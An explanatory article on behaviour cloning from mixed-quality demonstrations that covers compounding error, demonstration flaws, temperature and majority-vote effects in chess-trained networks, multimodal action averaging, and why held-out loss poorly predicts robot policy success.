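# Behaviour cloning from mixed-quality demonstrations: when it copies noise and when it generalises to new goals

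## What behaviour cloning learns from its data

Behaviour cloning teaches a machine a task by example. A person or a program performs the task many times while a computer records what the performer observed and did at each moment. A neural network is then trained, by supervised learning, to predict the recorded action from the recorded observation. The training uses no reward or score. Behaviour cloning is the simplest form of imitation learning, in which a system learns a skill from another agent's behaviour. It dates back at least to Pomerleau's work on self-driving vehicles in the late 1980s, and most large robot-control systems are now based on it.

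A policy is a rule, here a neural network, that gives a probability for each action in each situation. A demonstration, or trajectory, is the sequence of observations and actions recorded during one attempt at a task. A rollout is one run of the trained policy in the real or simulated environment, and the success rate is the share of rollouts that complete the task within the time limit.

Real demonstrations vary in quality, though textbooks usually call the demonstrator an "expert". Operators differ in skill, scripted controllers sometimes fail, and automatic checks label some failed runs as successes. An uncurated log, meaning a record of ordinary activity that nobody made for training or checked for quality, is likely to be worse still. A policy trained on such data might reproduce the flaws or average them away, and it might or might not cope with goals and scenes that no demonstration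 shows. According to the survey by Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, an imitator is not generally expected to outperform the agent it imitates.

### The training objective

Write o for an observation, a for an action, and π(a | o) for the probability that the policy gives to that action after that observation. Over N recorded pairs, training adjusts the network to make this average as large as possible:

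(1/N) × Σ log π(aᵢ | oᵢ)

Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, write the same objective as a sum, which has the same solution. The logarithm heavily penalises the policy for giving a recorded action a low probability. An action given probability 0.5 contributes −0.7 to the sum, and one given 0.01 contributes −4.6.

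Suppose a wheeled robot meets a post in its path, and in ten demonstrations the operators steer left eight times and right twice. If the policy gives "left" probability p, its average score is 0.8 ln p + 0.2 ln(1 − p). The score is highest at p = 0.8, where it is −0.50, compared with −0.69 at p = 0.5 and −0.93 at p = 0.99. The best-scoring policy therefore reproduces the operators' mix, even if the right turns were mistakes. If it samples its actions, it turns right two times in ten.

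When the action is a number, such as a steering angle, and the network outputs a single value trained on squared error, the optimal output is the mean of the demonstrated actions. Eight turns of 30 degrees left and two of 30 degrees right average to 18 degrees left, an angle that no operator chose and that may lead into the post. Many current robot policies use diffusion models, generative networks that can in principle represent several distinct options separately, though Lazzati and colleagues saw little sign of distinct options in the ones they trained.

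In *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning*, Ghugare, Geist and colleagues (2024) write out the policy that cloning recovers from several demonstrators' pooled data. In each situation, the policy mixes the demonstrators' habits, weighting each demonstrator by the probability that they were the one who got there. If only clumsy operators get into a situation, the policy learns what to do there from them alone, however many skilled operators contributed data elsewhere.

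### Why good prediction can still end in failed rollouts

A network can predict unseen demonstrations very well and still fail once it takes control. Ordinary supervised learning assumes that test examples come from the same source as training examples, but a policy in control breaks this assumption because its actions affect what it observes next. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) starts from this problem. *Data Quality in Imitation Learning* (Belkhale, Cui and Sadigh, 2023) describes a single step, in which a slightly wrong action leads to a state slightly different from the recorded one, which in turn affects the next prediction. Through this process, usually called compounding error, small deviations can carry the policy into situations that the data do not contain, where it makes larger ones.

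Even a small error rate makes a mistake likely over a long task. If a policy has a 1% chance of picking a wrong action at each step, independently of the other steps, its chance of making at least one error in 100 steps is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A robot that acts 20 times a second takes 500 steps in 25 seconds, which raises the chance above 99%.

An error need not lead to failure. If the policy gets straight back on track, a 1% error rate loses one step in a hundred. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) calculates the loss at the opposite extreme, where the policy never recovers. With error rate ε and a task of T steps, the first error falls at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹, and the policy loses all T − t + 1 steps from step t onward. At an error rate of one in a thousand, the expected loss is 4.9 steps out of 100 or 18.8 out of 200, so doubling the length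 of the task nearly quadruples the loss. With instant recovery, the expected losses would be 0.1 and 0.2 steps.

Ross and Bagnell turned this into a general worst-case bound:

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

Here J is the expected total cost of a run, π* is the demonstrator's policy, and T, the horizon, is the number of steps. The bound assumes that each step costs between 0 and 1, and it is usually stated for a demonstrator who always acts the same way in the same situation. The error rate ε is the probability of departing from the demonstrator's action, averaged over all the situations the demonstrator visits, recorded or not, so a low training loss on a handful of recordings does not establish that ε is low. The cost does grow this fast in some tasks, but in many it grows more slowly. For a 1% error rate and 100 steps, the bound allows all 100 steps to be lost, while the calculation that assumes the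 policy never recovers from an error gives a loss of 37 steps.

The extra loss can grow linearly with the horizon T if two further conditions hold. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that the extra loss is at most uTε when ε measures errors in the situations that the policy itself reaches, and when a single wrong action adds at most u to the total loss of a run that the demonstrator then completes. The paper's algorithm, DAgger, works towards the first condition by running the policy and having the demonstrator label the situations it reaches with the right action. With a fixed set of recordings, no demonstrator is available to do this, so the policy can learn to recover from mistakes only if the data already shows how, perhaps because a demonstrator slipped and recovered.

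More recent theory shows that the error can grow more slowly or more quickly than the square of the horizon. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) proves that with a log-probability training objective, a deterministic demonstrator and the same policy acting at every step, the error grows only linearly with the horizon, and does not grow at all if the total reward of a run has a fixed ceiling. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that when actions are continuous quantities such as forces, the error of a smooth, deterministic policy can grow exponentially with the horizon, even in a system that damps out disturbances by itself, unless the demonstrations are sufficiently spread out.

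The first result is less encouraging for mixed-quality data. When demonstrations from operators of uneven skill are pooled without labels, they resemble demonstrations from one operator who acts partly at random. For random demonstrators, Foster and colleagues found that the squared dependence on the horizon is unavoidable in general, though it can be avoided if the task tolerates mistakes. There are also practical ways around the exponential result, such as action chunking, which means predicting several future actions at once and executing them before observing again. In simulations by Simchowitz and colleagues, action chunking reduced the accumulated error on a system they had designed to be hard.

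Held-out loss, the prediction error on demonstrations kept out of training, measures a policy's performance only in the demonstrator's situations, so it can be a poor guide to how well the policy will do when run. In *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, Park and Levine (2026) trained policies on two simulated manipulation tasks and found that they succeeded much more often at the end of training than when held-out loss was lowest.

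### What can be wrong with a demonstration

Belkhale and colleagues write that researchers have used "quality" for both the demonstrator's skill and the range of situations in the data, and they consider both meanings incomplete. They propose calling a dataset good to the extent that a policy trained on it visits the same states as the demonstrator did. Quality then depends on the learning algorithm and the number of demonstrations as well as on the recordings, so the same recordings may suit one algorithm better than another. Distinguishing the ways a recording can be flawed is still useful, because different flaws need different remedies.

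Random errors vary from one occasion or demonstrator to the next. For example, a hand may tremble, or it may overshoot sometimes to the left and sometimes to the right. Averaging over many recordings can remove these errors, but it keeps systematic errors, which most demonstrators make in the same situation.

Bedi (2026), in *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics*, compared flaws roughly along this line in a small pick-and-place simulator, spoiling 40% of the demonstrations in each case. Adding shaky or truncated recordings lowered the policy's success rate from 72% of rollouts with clean data to 55%. Adding recordings in which the gripper let go of the object halfway to the goal lowered it from 63% to 36%. Early release thus did more harm, but the figures are rough because each condition had three training runs and the two clean-data baselines differ by nine points. The milder flaws can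 also lower success considerably with 150 demonstrations, although truncation is not strictly random error because it always removes the end of a recording.

Conflicting strategies are harder to call a flaw. Passing the post on either the left or the right is fine, but combining the two causes a problem. The same may happen with two ways of grasping a cup, or with two operators who prefer to do subtasks in different orders. A dataset can have this problem even if every demonstration in it is competent.

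Slowness is a milder defect, but it still affects results. *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data* (Guo, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reports that on one task in a widely used robotics dataset with six operators, the recordings of the two least experienced lasted 1.93 times as long as those of the two most experienced. A policy that copies the slow pace may do everything right and still run out of time. Slow recordings also lengthen the horizon, which gives errors more steps to compound, and each usually supplies more training pairs, so the slowest operators have the most weight in training.

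Some demonstrations never reach the goal. Much robotics research excludes these from the start. Lazzati and colleagues, for example, assume that demonstrations are successful, though not necessarily optimal. A log of ordinary activity may contain failed attempts, but many of the steps in them may still have been sound.

In practice, the categories overlap within one recording. *RoboDrop* (2026), a study of data selection for robot policies, identified poor demonstrations that included one in which the robot knocked over a cup and then made repeated corrections. In another, it touched a drawer handle without moving the drawer, and in a third, it made little progress for a long stretch and then moved abruptly near the target. The first demonstration contains an error, but a policy may also learn from it how to correct one.

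### What can be new when the policy is in use

A cloned policy may generalise to some kinds of new situation and not to others. Whether it does depends in each case on coverage, which is how much of the range of situations and goals met in use also appears in the data.

The mildest kind of novelty is a new starting position for the robot or an object, with the task and objects still familiar. Small shifts are often harmless. In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) moved the target object by 10 centimetres in simulation, and the policy followed it by sight. When they swapped two objects, the policy often went to whichever one was now in the familiar place. On a real robot arm, conventional training on 400 demonstrations gave 3 successes in 40 attempts at unseen positions. The figure rose to 35 in 40 when the 400 demonstrations were recorded in layouts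 where the same instruction called for different movements, and the contrasting examples were trained together.

In goal-conditioned cloning, the policy also receives a goal as an input, and training uses a state reached later in the same demonstration as that goal. A separate difficulty arises when a familiar start and a familiar goal are paired for the first time. Suppose some recordings lead from the kitchen to the hall and others from the hall to the garden. The training data include the kitchen as a start and the garden as a goal, but never the two together. To get from the kitchen to the garden, the policy must join parts of different demonstrations, which is called stitching. More recordings of the same two trips would not supply the missing pair, and Ghugare and colleagues show that some pairs stay absent even from an infinite dataset. Offline reinforcement learning, which learns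 from a fixed dataset by estimating how much reward each action leads to, can join such routes because its estimates pass backwards from one recording to another.

The remaining kind is an unseen scene, object or instruction. *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) sorts such changes by whether they alter the image, the wording of the instruction, the behaviour required, or some combination. For the task "put carrot on plate", different lighting alters only the image, asking for "the orange object" alters only the wording, and a larger carrot may need a different grip. In 885 trials on a real robot, three policies generally handled purely visual changes better than changes that required new behaviour, with the exception of changes in camera viewpoint.

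Simulated tests give a similar ordering. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that a policy succeeded in 97% of standard trials on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. Without further training, it succeeded in 94% of trials with new backgrounds and 95% with new lighting, but only 66% with new camera viewpoints and 61% with new robot starting states. In *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), a different policy, OpenVLA-OFT, scored 93% with new backgrounds and 32% with new robot starting states. Both policies handled new backgrounds better than new starting states, but *RoboSeed* cautions that the categories are not equally hard, so the gaps do not isolate a cause. The recorded movements remain valid when the background changes, but a new starting pose requires movements that the demonstrations may not contain.

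## When cloning averages mistakes away and when it keeps them

Where the data cover a situation well, a cloned policy's behaviour depends on the mix of actions recorded there and on how the policy chooses among them. It can sample an action from its learned probabilities or always take the most probable one. When the demonstrators are flawed, these two rules can lead to very different results.

### Sampling gives average performance

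Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, analyse a simple case. A group of k demonstrators face the same range of situations, and each recorded action comes from one of them, picked at random. Given unlimited data and a network that can represent any policy, the policy π̂ that scores best on the training objective is the average of the demonstrators' policies:

π̂(a | o) = (1/k) × Σ πᵢ(a | o)

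Suppose that each action earns a certain reward in each situation. A policy's expected reward is the sum of these rewards weighted by the policy's probabilities, so averaging the policies also averages their expected rewards:

R(π̂) = (1/k) × Σ R(πᵢ) ≤ max R(πᵢ)

If three demonstrators choose correctly 90%, 70% and 50% of the time, a policy that samples from their mixture is right 70% of the time. It does better than the worst demonstrator but cannot do better than the best.

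This argument concerns single decisions, but it extends to whole tasks if all the demonstrators start from the same range of positions and the policy observes everything relevant, including the time elapsed. In each situation, cloning weights demonstrators by how often they reach it, so the policy reaches each situation as often as the pooled demonstrations do. Its expected total reward therefore equals the average over the demonstrations.

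Results from small datasets roughly agree. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, cloned half-trained programs on two simulated walking tasks and seven Atari games. The clone scored below the demonstrations' average on six of the nine tasks and above it on three. It beat the best demonstration only on the game Q*bert, with 1,014 points against 850. Each clone learned from at most ten recordings, so some of the shortfall may come from lack of data rather than the demonstrators' mistakes.

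The proof assumes that every demonstrator supplies an equal share of the data in every situation. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) drop this assumption in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*. They show that sampling can beat both demonstrators when there are two, but only if each tends to supply more of the data where they are better. Suppose that two kinds of task are equally common, and that Ann gets 90% of the first kind right and 50% of the second, while Ben does the reverse. Each averages 70%, and so does an even mixture. If Ann records 80% of the demonstrations of the first kind and Ben 80% of the second, the mixture is right 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 82% of the time. Workplace demonstrations could follow this pattern, since people often do the jobs they are good at.

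### Choosing the most probable action

A setting called temperature, written τ, moves a policy between the two rules. It usually raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to sum to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the policy unchanged, and a temperature near 0 puts almost all the probability on the action that was already most probable.

Zhang and colleagues compare low-temperature sampling to a majority vote. The cloned policy adds up the demonstrators' preferences, and sampling at a low temperature favours the action with the most support. The right action needs only more votes than any other single action, not more than half. They prove that sampling at a low enough temperature beats the best demonstrator if and only if always taking the most probable action does.

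The votes can all come from one demonstrator who acts many times in the same situation. Suppose the demonstrator picks at random among n actions with probability ρ and otherwise picks the right one. The right action then has probability (1 − ρ) + ρ/n, and every other action has probability ρ/n. The right action is the most likely for any ρ below 1, so the vote recovers it as long as the noise does not favour any particular wrong action.

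Take five actions and a demonstrator who picks at random 40% of the time. The right action has probability 0.6 + 0.4/5 = 0.68, and each of the four wrong ones has 0.08. If a task needs 20 correct steps in a row, temperature makes a large difference:

| Temperature | Chance of the right action at one step | Chance of 20 right actions in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain sampling) | 0.68 | 0.0004 |
| 0.5 | 0.948 | 0.34 |
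| 0.25 | 0.9992 | 0.98 |
| Near 0 (most probable action) | 1 | 1 |

These figures assume that the policy has learned the probabilities exactly. With one recorded visit to each state, a policy that memorises the recording is wrong in 32% of states at any temperature. With three visits per state and ties broken at random, the most frequent action is wrong in 19% of states, and with five visits it is wrong in 9%. A network that treats similar states alike can do better because it combines the actions recorded in them.

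Cloning can also average away mistakes when several demonstrators have different strengths. Zhang and colleagues consider k demonstrators who each act perfectly in their own part of the task and at random elsewhere. With three demonstrators and five actions, the specialist in each part always picks the right action, and the other two each pick it a fifth of the time. Averaged over the three, the right action has a probability of about 47% and each wrong action about 13%. A policy that samples from this mixture is therefore right 47% of the time, the same as each demonstrator alone if the three parts are equally common. A policy that takes the most probable action is always right.

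The result depends on the non-specialists acting at random. If the other two share a habit, such as always turning left when unsure, the wrong action gets two votes against one. In a small simulation by the same authors, five labellers sorted data into ten classes, each using a differently distorted version of the correct rule. A model trained on their labels beat the best labeller when the distortions were large and the temperature was low.

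### The chess experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on human mistakes by training networks on chess games. The games came from a collection of about one billion played on the website Lichess between January and October 2023. Each network had 50 million parameters and learned to predict the text of a game one character at a time. The text included the moves and the result, but no ratings, rules or picture of the board.

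The researchers trained three networks only on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. They measured each network's rating over 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, set to three of its weaker levels. A network lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

At a temperature of 0.001, the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at around 1500. The paper later gives a rating nearer 1450 for the first network, still 450 points above the strongest player in its training data. On the closely related Elo scale, a 400-point lead corresponds to an expected score of about 0.91 per game, counting a draw as half. These two networks outperformed their training players only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts. The third network, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not exceed that rating at any temperature.

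The improvement came mostly from a small share of positions. The researchers took 100 games that the 1000-cap network had played at the lowest temperature. At every move, they compared its choice with 100 alternatives sampled at temperature 1, using Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning. Low temperature raised that chance by 2.15 percentage points on average, and by more than 5 points in some positions. This is consistent with weak players making reasonable moves most of the time and blundering in different ways. At low temperature, the network chose Stockfish's preferred move only 30% of the time, compared with 23% at temperature 1, so lowering the temperature removed bad moves more than it found the best ones.

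Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third network failed because its data were less diverse. They suppose that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated player who makes random mistakes. To check, they measured how widely players' moves varied in positions with more than 100 recorded moves. The variation was largest in the data capped at 1000 and smallest in the data capped at 1500.

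The paper presents this as a hypothesis, and the evidence for it is thin. The evidence comes from three datasets and covers only common positions, mainly openings and endgames, because most middle-game positions occur once. The two successful networks also stopped at about the same level despite having different caps, which might mean that 1500 was the most a network of this size could reach without seeing the board. Some of the gain at low temperature may come from suppressing the network's own errors, including illegal moves, as well as the players' errors.

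Maia, an earlier family of chess networks trained to predict human moves, also plays above the level of the players it learned from, according to Lichess' *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*. The announcement compares playing the version trained on 1100-rated players to playing a committee of them. That version's Lichess profile has shown a rapid rating of 1502.

### When most demonstrators make the same mistake

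A cloned policy that always takes the most probable action keeps any mistake that is more common than the right action. Suppose 60% of operators grasp a jug by its lid, which comes off, and 40% use the handle. This policy always fails, while sampling from the learned distribution succeeds 40% of the time. Lowering the sampling temperature therefore makes such mistakes more frequent, and more data from the same operators only reinforces the wrong grasp.

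The most common action can also be wrong when no operator has made a mistake. Operators often pause for varying lengths of time before a delicate step. If the policy's observations don't show how long the pause has lasted, "wait" may be the recorded action 90% of the time. A policy that samples its actions will wait for about ten steps and then continue, but one that always takes the most probable action will never resume.

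Human errors tend to cluster in particular situations. In *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016) studied 24.6 million decisions by amateur chess players and 880,000 by top players. All were made in positions with at most six pieces, for which computers have worked out the correct result of every move. For each position, the researchers calculated the share of legal moves that were blunders, meaning moves that turn a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss. Among amateurs, raising this share by 0.2 increased the blunder rate more than an extra 600 rating points reduced it.

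In some common positions, stronger players blundered as often as weaker ones, and in a few they blundered more often. Adding skilled demonstrators would not correct the vote in those positions. The study does not establish how often the vote would be wrong, because even frequent blunders can be split among several bad moves, leaving the right move the most popular.

Many methods for learning from flawed demonstrations assume that the majority is right. *Robust Imitation Learning from Noisy Demonstrations* (2020) requires more than half of the data to come from the expert and calls this a typical assumption. *Restoring Noisy Demonstration for Imitation Learning With Diffusion Models* (2025) describes an earlier method that gives more weight to the most common behaviour, which it assumes is clean and optimal. Estimating each demonstrator's skill is one way to relax the assumption that the majority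 is right.

Abreu and colleagues tested when a vote can pick the right answer even though most voters are wrong. They created simulated experts with partly false beliefs about a fictional world, had them write paragraphs about it, and trained the language model GPT-2 on the results. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it always chose its most probable answer. On an average question, about 20 experts agreed on the correct answer, while the other 80 were split among many false ones. When the model sampled its answers at temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to the experts' 20%.

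This works because the experimenters drew each expert's errors independently. For misconceptions that many people share, Abreu and colleagues propose relying on specialists, whose correct statements can outnumber the misconception if they write mostly about what they know. In a second experiment, each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, concentrated in certain topics. With enough experts, the model became almost perfectly accurate, and it did better the more closely they kept to their own topics. But the false beliefs were still random substitutions, so the experiment supports the proposal only indirectly. For robot data, the proposal would require skilled operators to supply most of the recordings of the steps that others get wrong.

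### Averaging between two valid routes

With continuous actions, training on squared error averages out random error in the demonstrations without any change of temperature. If an operator's steering angle varies by 5 degrees around the right value, the mean of 25 independent recordings typically varies by only 1 degree. But if every operator steers 3 degrees too far, the mean is also 3 degrees too far.

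The mean fails when there is more than one good action, as with the turns around the post. Hudson, Durugkar and colleagues (2022) point out in *ABC* that a policy that outputs a single bell curve of probability has the same problem, because the best-fitting curve is centred on the mean. Its most probable action may then be one that nobody demonstrated.

*Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (Datres, Rodriguez et al., 2026) tested this on four simulated navigation tasks with between 2 and 16 valid routes. The policy saw one image at the start and had to predict all 60 steps. A policy trained to predict the mean never succeeded on any of the four tasks, or on a real surgical robot whose demonstrations showed two ways to grasp a piece of tissue. Another policy learned only one of the two grasps and succeeded 85% of the time. A policy therefore does not have to learn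 every valid option, as long as it commits to one.

A mixture policy can represent the options separately by outputting several bell curves, each with its own centre, width and weight. It picks a curve at random according to the weights and draws an action from it. For the post, one curve could be centred at 30 degrees left with a weight of 0.8 and another at 30 degrees right with a weight of 0.2.

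Taking the most probable action here doesn't always follow the majority, because the height of a curve depends on its width as well as its weight. If 80% of demonstrators turn left, varying by 5 degrees, and 20% turn right, varying by only 1 degree, the right-hand peak is higher (0.2/1 against 0.8/5).

Diffusion policies reach a similar result by another method. Training adds random noise to recorded action sequences and teaches the network to predict that noise. To act, the policy starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise in many small steps. Different starting noise can lead to different routes, so the policy does not have to average them.

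A policy that generates actions from noise can still produce invalid actions between the routes. Datres and colleagues prove that if such a policy maps noise to actions smoothly, it cannot give much probability to many widely separated options. To cover them all, it must either switch sharply from one to the next as the noise changes or map some of the noise to actions between them. In their two tasks with 16 routes, the policies that generate actions from noise found nearly all the routes but succeeded in only 37% to 52% of rollouts.

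One remedy is to sample many action sequences from the policy and run a typical one instead of averaging them. *KDPE* (Rosasco, Ceola and colleagues, 2025) draws 100 sequences from a diffusion policy at each decision and runs the one whose final action lies where the samples are densest. On seven simulated tasks, this raised average success from 84.9% to 88.2%, while running the least typical sequence lowered it to 71.6%.

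The gains were largest on tasks that need precision and on data from operators of mixed skill. In a test variant with slightly altered object colours, the method raised success on one assembly task from 79.7% to 90.0% with mixed-skill data, but only from 93.7% to 94.0% with data from proficient operators. But on another task with mixed-skill data, success fell by about one point. Rosasco and colleagues also note that a rare action sometimes gets a robot out of an unfamiliar state.

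Trained diffusion policies often lose the less common option anyway. On Push-T, a simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block into place, *Immiscible Diffusion Policy* (2026) reports that an ordinary diffusion policy took the less common route in 2.4% of rollouts. Changing how training assigns noise to actions raised this to 35% with about the same success rate. On two tasks with four options each, the same change preserved all four options but lowered the success rate from 100% to 93% on one task and from 87% to 73% on the other. *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies* (2026) attributes the loss of options to how researchers build datasets. The same camera image almost never appears twice, so each image usually comes with a single recorded action, and a network that memorises the data has only that action to reproduce.

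Other recent work disputes that such policies succeed because they keep several options. In *Much Ado About Noising*, Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) compared policies trained on squared error with flow policies, close relatives of diffusion policies, on 28 benchmarks. With the same network designs, flow policies were clearly better on only a few tasks, mostly ones that need high precision. Replacing a flow policy's sampled action with the mean of 64 samples lowered success only from 97% to 95% on Push-T and from 80% to 76% on Tool-Hang, a precise insertion task. If the samples had been split between two routes, their mean should often have failed.

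Pan and colleagues attribute the flow policy's advantage mainly to computing the action in several steps, with noise added during training. When they replaced the human demonstrations with recordings of a policy that always acts the same way in the same situation, the flow policy still did better, with 72% success against 64%. That gap is smaller than the 20 points seen with human data, so variation between human demonstrations may account for part of the advantage.

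The two sets of results are compatible, because most standard benchmarks rarely offer a choice of route. Datres and colleagues estimated the average number of distinct options per situation at between 1.0 and 1.25 in five common simulated benchmarks, and at up to 2.3 in their tissue-grasping data. Even when the average is close to one, a few situations can still offer more than one route, as on Push-T. Datres and colleagues leave open whether large collections of real robot data offer equally few choices.

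## Does fitting the demonstrations too closely do harm?

If the network memorises each recording, mistakes included, it won't learn to follow the majority when demonstrators disagree. This memorising is called overfitting. As training continues, the loss on the training data keeps falling, while the loss on held-out data falls and then rises. The usual advice is early stopping, which means keeping the version of the network with the lowest held-out loss.

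Researchers in robot learning adopted this practice. Codevilla, Santana and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, trained driving policies on 100 hours of simulated driving and held out two more hours. They measured the error on those two hours every 20,000 training steps and stopped training once it had risen three times.

Early stopping seems to matter more when the demonstrations are flawed. In *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) summarise and then challenge the standard account, that a network first learns what the training examples have in common and only later fits labels that can't be predicted from the input. An operator's random slips are such labels, so on this account stopping in time should leave a policy that has learned the task but not the slips.

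In robotics, however, policies often keep improving long after held-out loss starts to rise.

### Success can rise while held-out loss grows

Park and Levine built OCBench, a set of 28 simulated manipulation tasks, to study this and other oddities of cloning under controlled conditions. Its demonstrations come from scripts that mimic human ones. For each phase of a task, such as grasping or lifting, a script picks random waypoints and joins them with smooth curves. It also varies the speed, the grasp and the order of work, and sometimes includes a mistake and a recovery. A single graphics processor can generate up to 200,000 steps a second, so researchers can draw as many demonstrations as they like from the same source.

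To study overfitting, Park and Levine trained flow policies on 30,000 demonstrations of placing two blocks, and on 10,000 of a longer task with blocks, a drawer and a window. On both tasks, held-out loss kept increasing while the success rate generally stayed level or rose. A preliminary test with camera images instead of exact object positions showed the same pattern.

In *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data*, Kripner and Straka (2026) trained π0.5, a large pretrained robot policy, to move a chess king between two named squares, and ran each trained policy 1,000 times in simulation. With 100 demonstrations, held-out loss was lowest after about 2,000 training steps and had more than doubled by the end of training, while success rose from zero to 10% over the same period. No policy succeeded before about 4,000 steps, so stopping at the lowest held-out loss would have produced a policy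 that never completed the task. With 10,000 demonstrations, success was still rising at the end of the longest runs, from 60% at 165,000 steps to 64% at 237,000. Training on the same data many times never lowered success by more than the measurement noise.

In their runs, success rose and fell between checkpoints (saved copies of the network) when the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the network, was constant. One checkpoint near the end of a run succeeded in 29% of trials. Continuing to the end at the same rate raised this to 49%, while shrinking the rate to zero over the same steps raised it to 60%. A drop between two checkpoints may therefore come from the learning rate rather than from overfitting to the demonstrations.

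Held-out loss can rise while a policy's choices get better, because the loss also depends on the policy's confidence. Suppose each situation has two possible actions. Early in training, the policy gives the recorded action probability 0.6 in 80% of held-out situations and 0.3 in the rest. The average loss, −log π(a | o), is 0.65. Later, the policy gives the recorded action probability 0.99 in 90% of situations and 0.0001 in the rest. It now makes half as many errors, but the loss has risen to 0.93 because the few confident errors account for most of it.

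For diffusion and flow policies, the loss is a less direct measure of the action. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026) explains that the loss measures how well the network repairs a corrupted recording, averaged over every level of corruption. After long training, the network pulls any corrupted input strongly towards actions it has seen. The right action in a new demonstration doesn't exactly match any of these, so many individual repairs are pulled strongly towards the wrong action. But the robot executes the result of the whole chain of repairs, which tends to end at a familiar action that suits the situation.

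This suggests measuring held-out action error instead, the distance between the action the policy finally outputs and the recorded one. *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation* (Allshire, Singh and colleagues, 2026) found that this error was the best offline predictor of success on real two-armed robots. The researchers ran each policy 50 times on each of three tasks: binning bottles, loading a dish rack and turning mugs upright. Training loss also predicted success, but held-out loss had no significant relation to it. For one type of policy, held-out loss fell and then rose while the robot's progress on the tasks kept improving.

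Held-out action error is also a limited guide to success. In Kripner and Straka's experiment, after about 79,000 steps, the error was 22 to 24 millimetres for all five dataset sizes, but success rates ranged from 8% to 48%.

Earlier studies found the same mismatch between prediction and success in policies other than diffusion and flow policies. In *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020), agents learned from recordings of people to follow instructions in a virtual playroom. The best-performing agents, which had also trained through interaction, predicted held-out human actions worse than agents trained by cloning alone. According to Cowling, the 2021 robomimic study found that the checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss could perform 50% to 100% worse than the best checkpoint.

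### Four policies on a low-cost arm

Cowling compared several offline measures on one real task, in which a small robot arm picks out a green ball placed with two red ones and drops it in a basket. The policies were ACT, which predicts a chunk of actions directly, a diffusion policy, and two policies built on pretrained vision-language models, SmolVLA and π0.5. Each learned from 12 to 200 demonstrations. Cowling scored 82 final checkpoints on 25 held-out demonstrations and compared the scores with the results of 930 rollouts on the arm.

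Lower held-out action error went with higher success, but mostly because both depend on the amount of data. The table gives rank correlations between error and success, where −1 would mean lower error always goes with higher success. The diffusion policy appears twice because Cowling also trained it on recordings with the operator's opening pause cut out.

| Policy | Action error and success | Expected from dataset size alone | Among policies trained on the same demonstrations |
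|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | −0.88 | −0.89 | +0.28 |
| SmolVLA | −0.68 | −0.62 | −0.08 |
| π0.5 | −0.55 | −0.50 | −0.22 |
| Diffusion policy, pauses cut | −0.48 | −0.48 | +0.11 |
| Diffusion policy, pauses kept | −0.23 | −0.34 | −0.16 |

None of the correlations in the last column differs reliably from zero, so the measure did not help choose between training runs on the same demonstrations. With about ten rollouts per checkpoint, however, only a strong relation would have been detectable.

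With 200 demonstrations, the types of policy with lower action error tended to succeed less often. The diffusion policy trained with the pauses had the lowest error and succeeded in 3 of 110 rollouts. This is partly an artefact, because Cowling scored each policy over the number of steps it executes before its next observation, and errors grow with distance into the future. The main reason is that this diffusion policy never moved the arm from its resting position in 96% of its rollouts. SmolVLA failed in the same way in 47% of rollouts. Held-out demonstrations cannot reveal this failure, because the operator always started moving eventually, and during the opening pause the correct prediction is to stay still. Cutting the pauses from the training data raised the diffusion policy's success from 2 in 40 rollouts to 34 in 70, a change that neither held-out measure predicted.

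Among rollouts in which the arm did start, lower held-out action error went with higher success. For SmolVLA, the correlation between error and success was −0.81. With 200 demonstrations, SmolVLA and π0.5 had almost equal errors, and they succeeded in 71% and 73% of the rollouts they started.

Across dataset sizes, lower training loss went with lower success. A network can fit 12 demonstrations almost perfectly, so the policies trained on 12 had the lowest loss, but they also had the lowest success. This is compatible with Allshire and colleagues' findings, because they mainly compared policies trained on one large collection, where a lower training loss means a closer fit to the same data.

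Early stopping on held-out loss would have ended every diffusion and SmolVLA run at its first saved checkpoint, a tenth of the way through training, when held-out action error was up to 41% higher than at the end. The gain from training longer depended on the amount of data. Ten times as many steps reduced the diffusion policy's action error by 29% with 200 demonstrations, but by only 2% with 12. For ACT, whose loss is itself an error in the actions, held-out loss and action error agreed, and both were nearly flat after the early stages. Cowling ran only final checkpoints on the arm, so we don't know how many successes early stopping would have lost. Kripner and Straka's result suggests that it can lose all of them.

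### When a larger dataset does slightly worse

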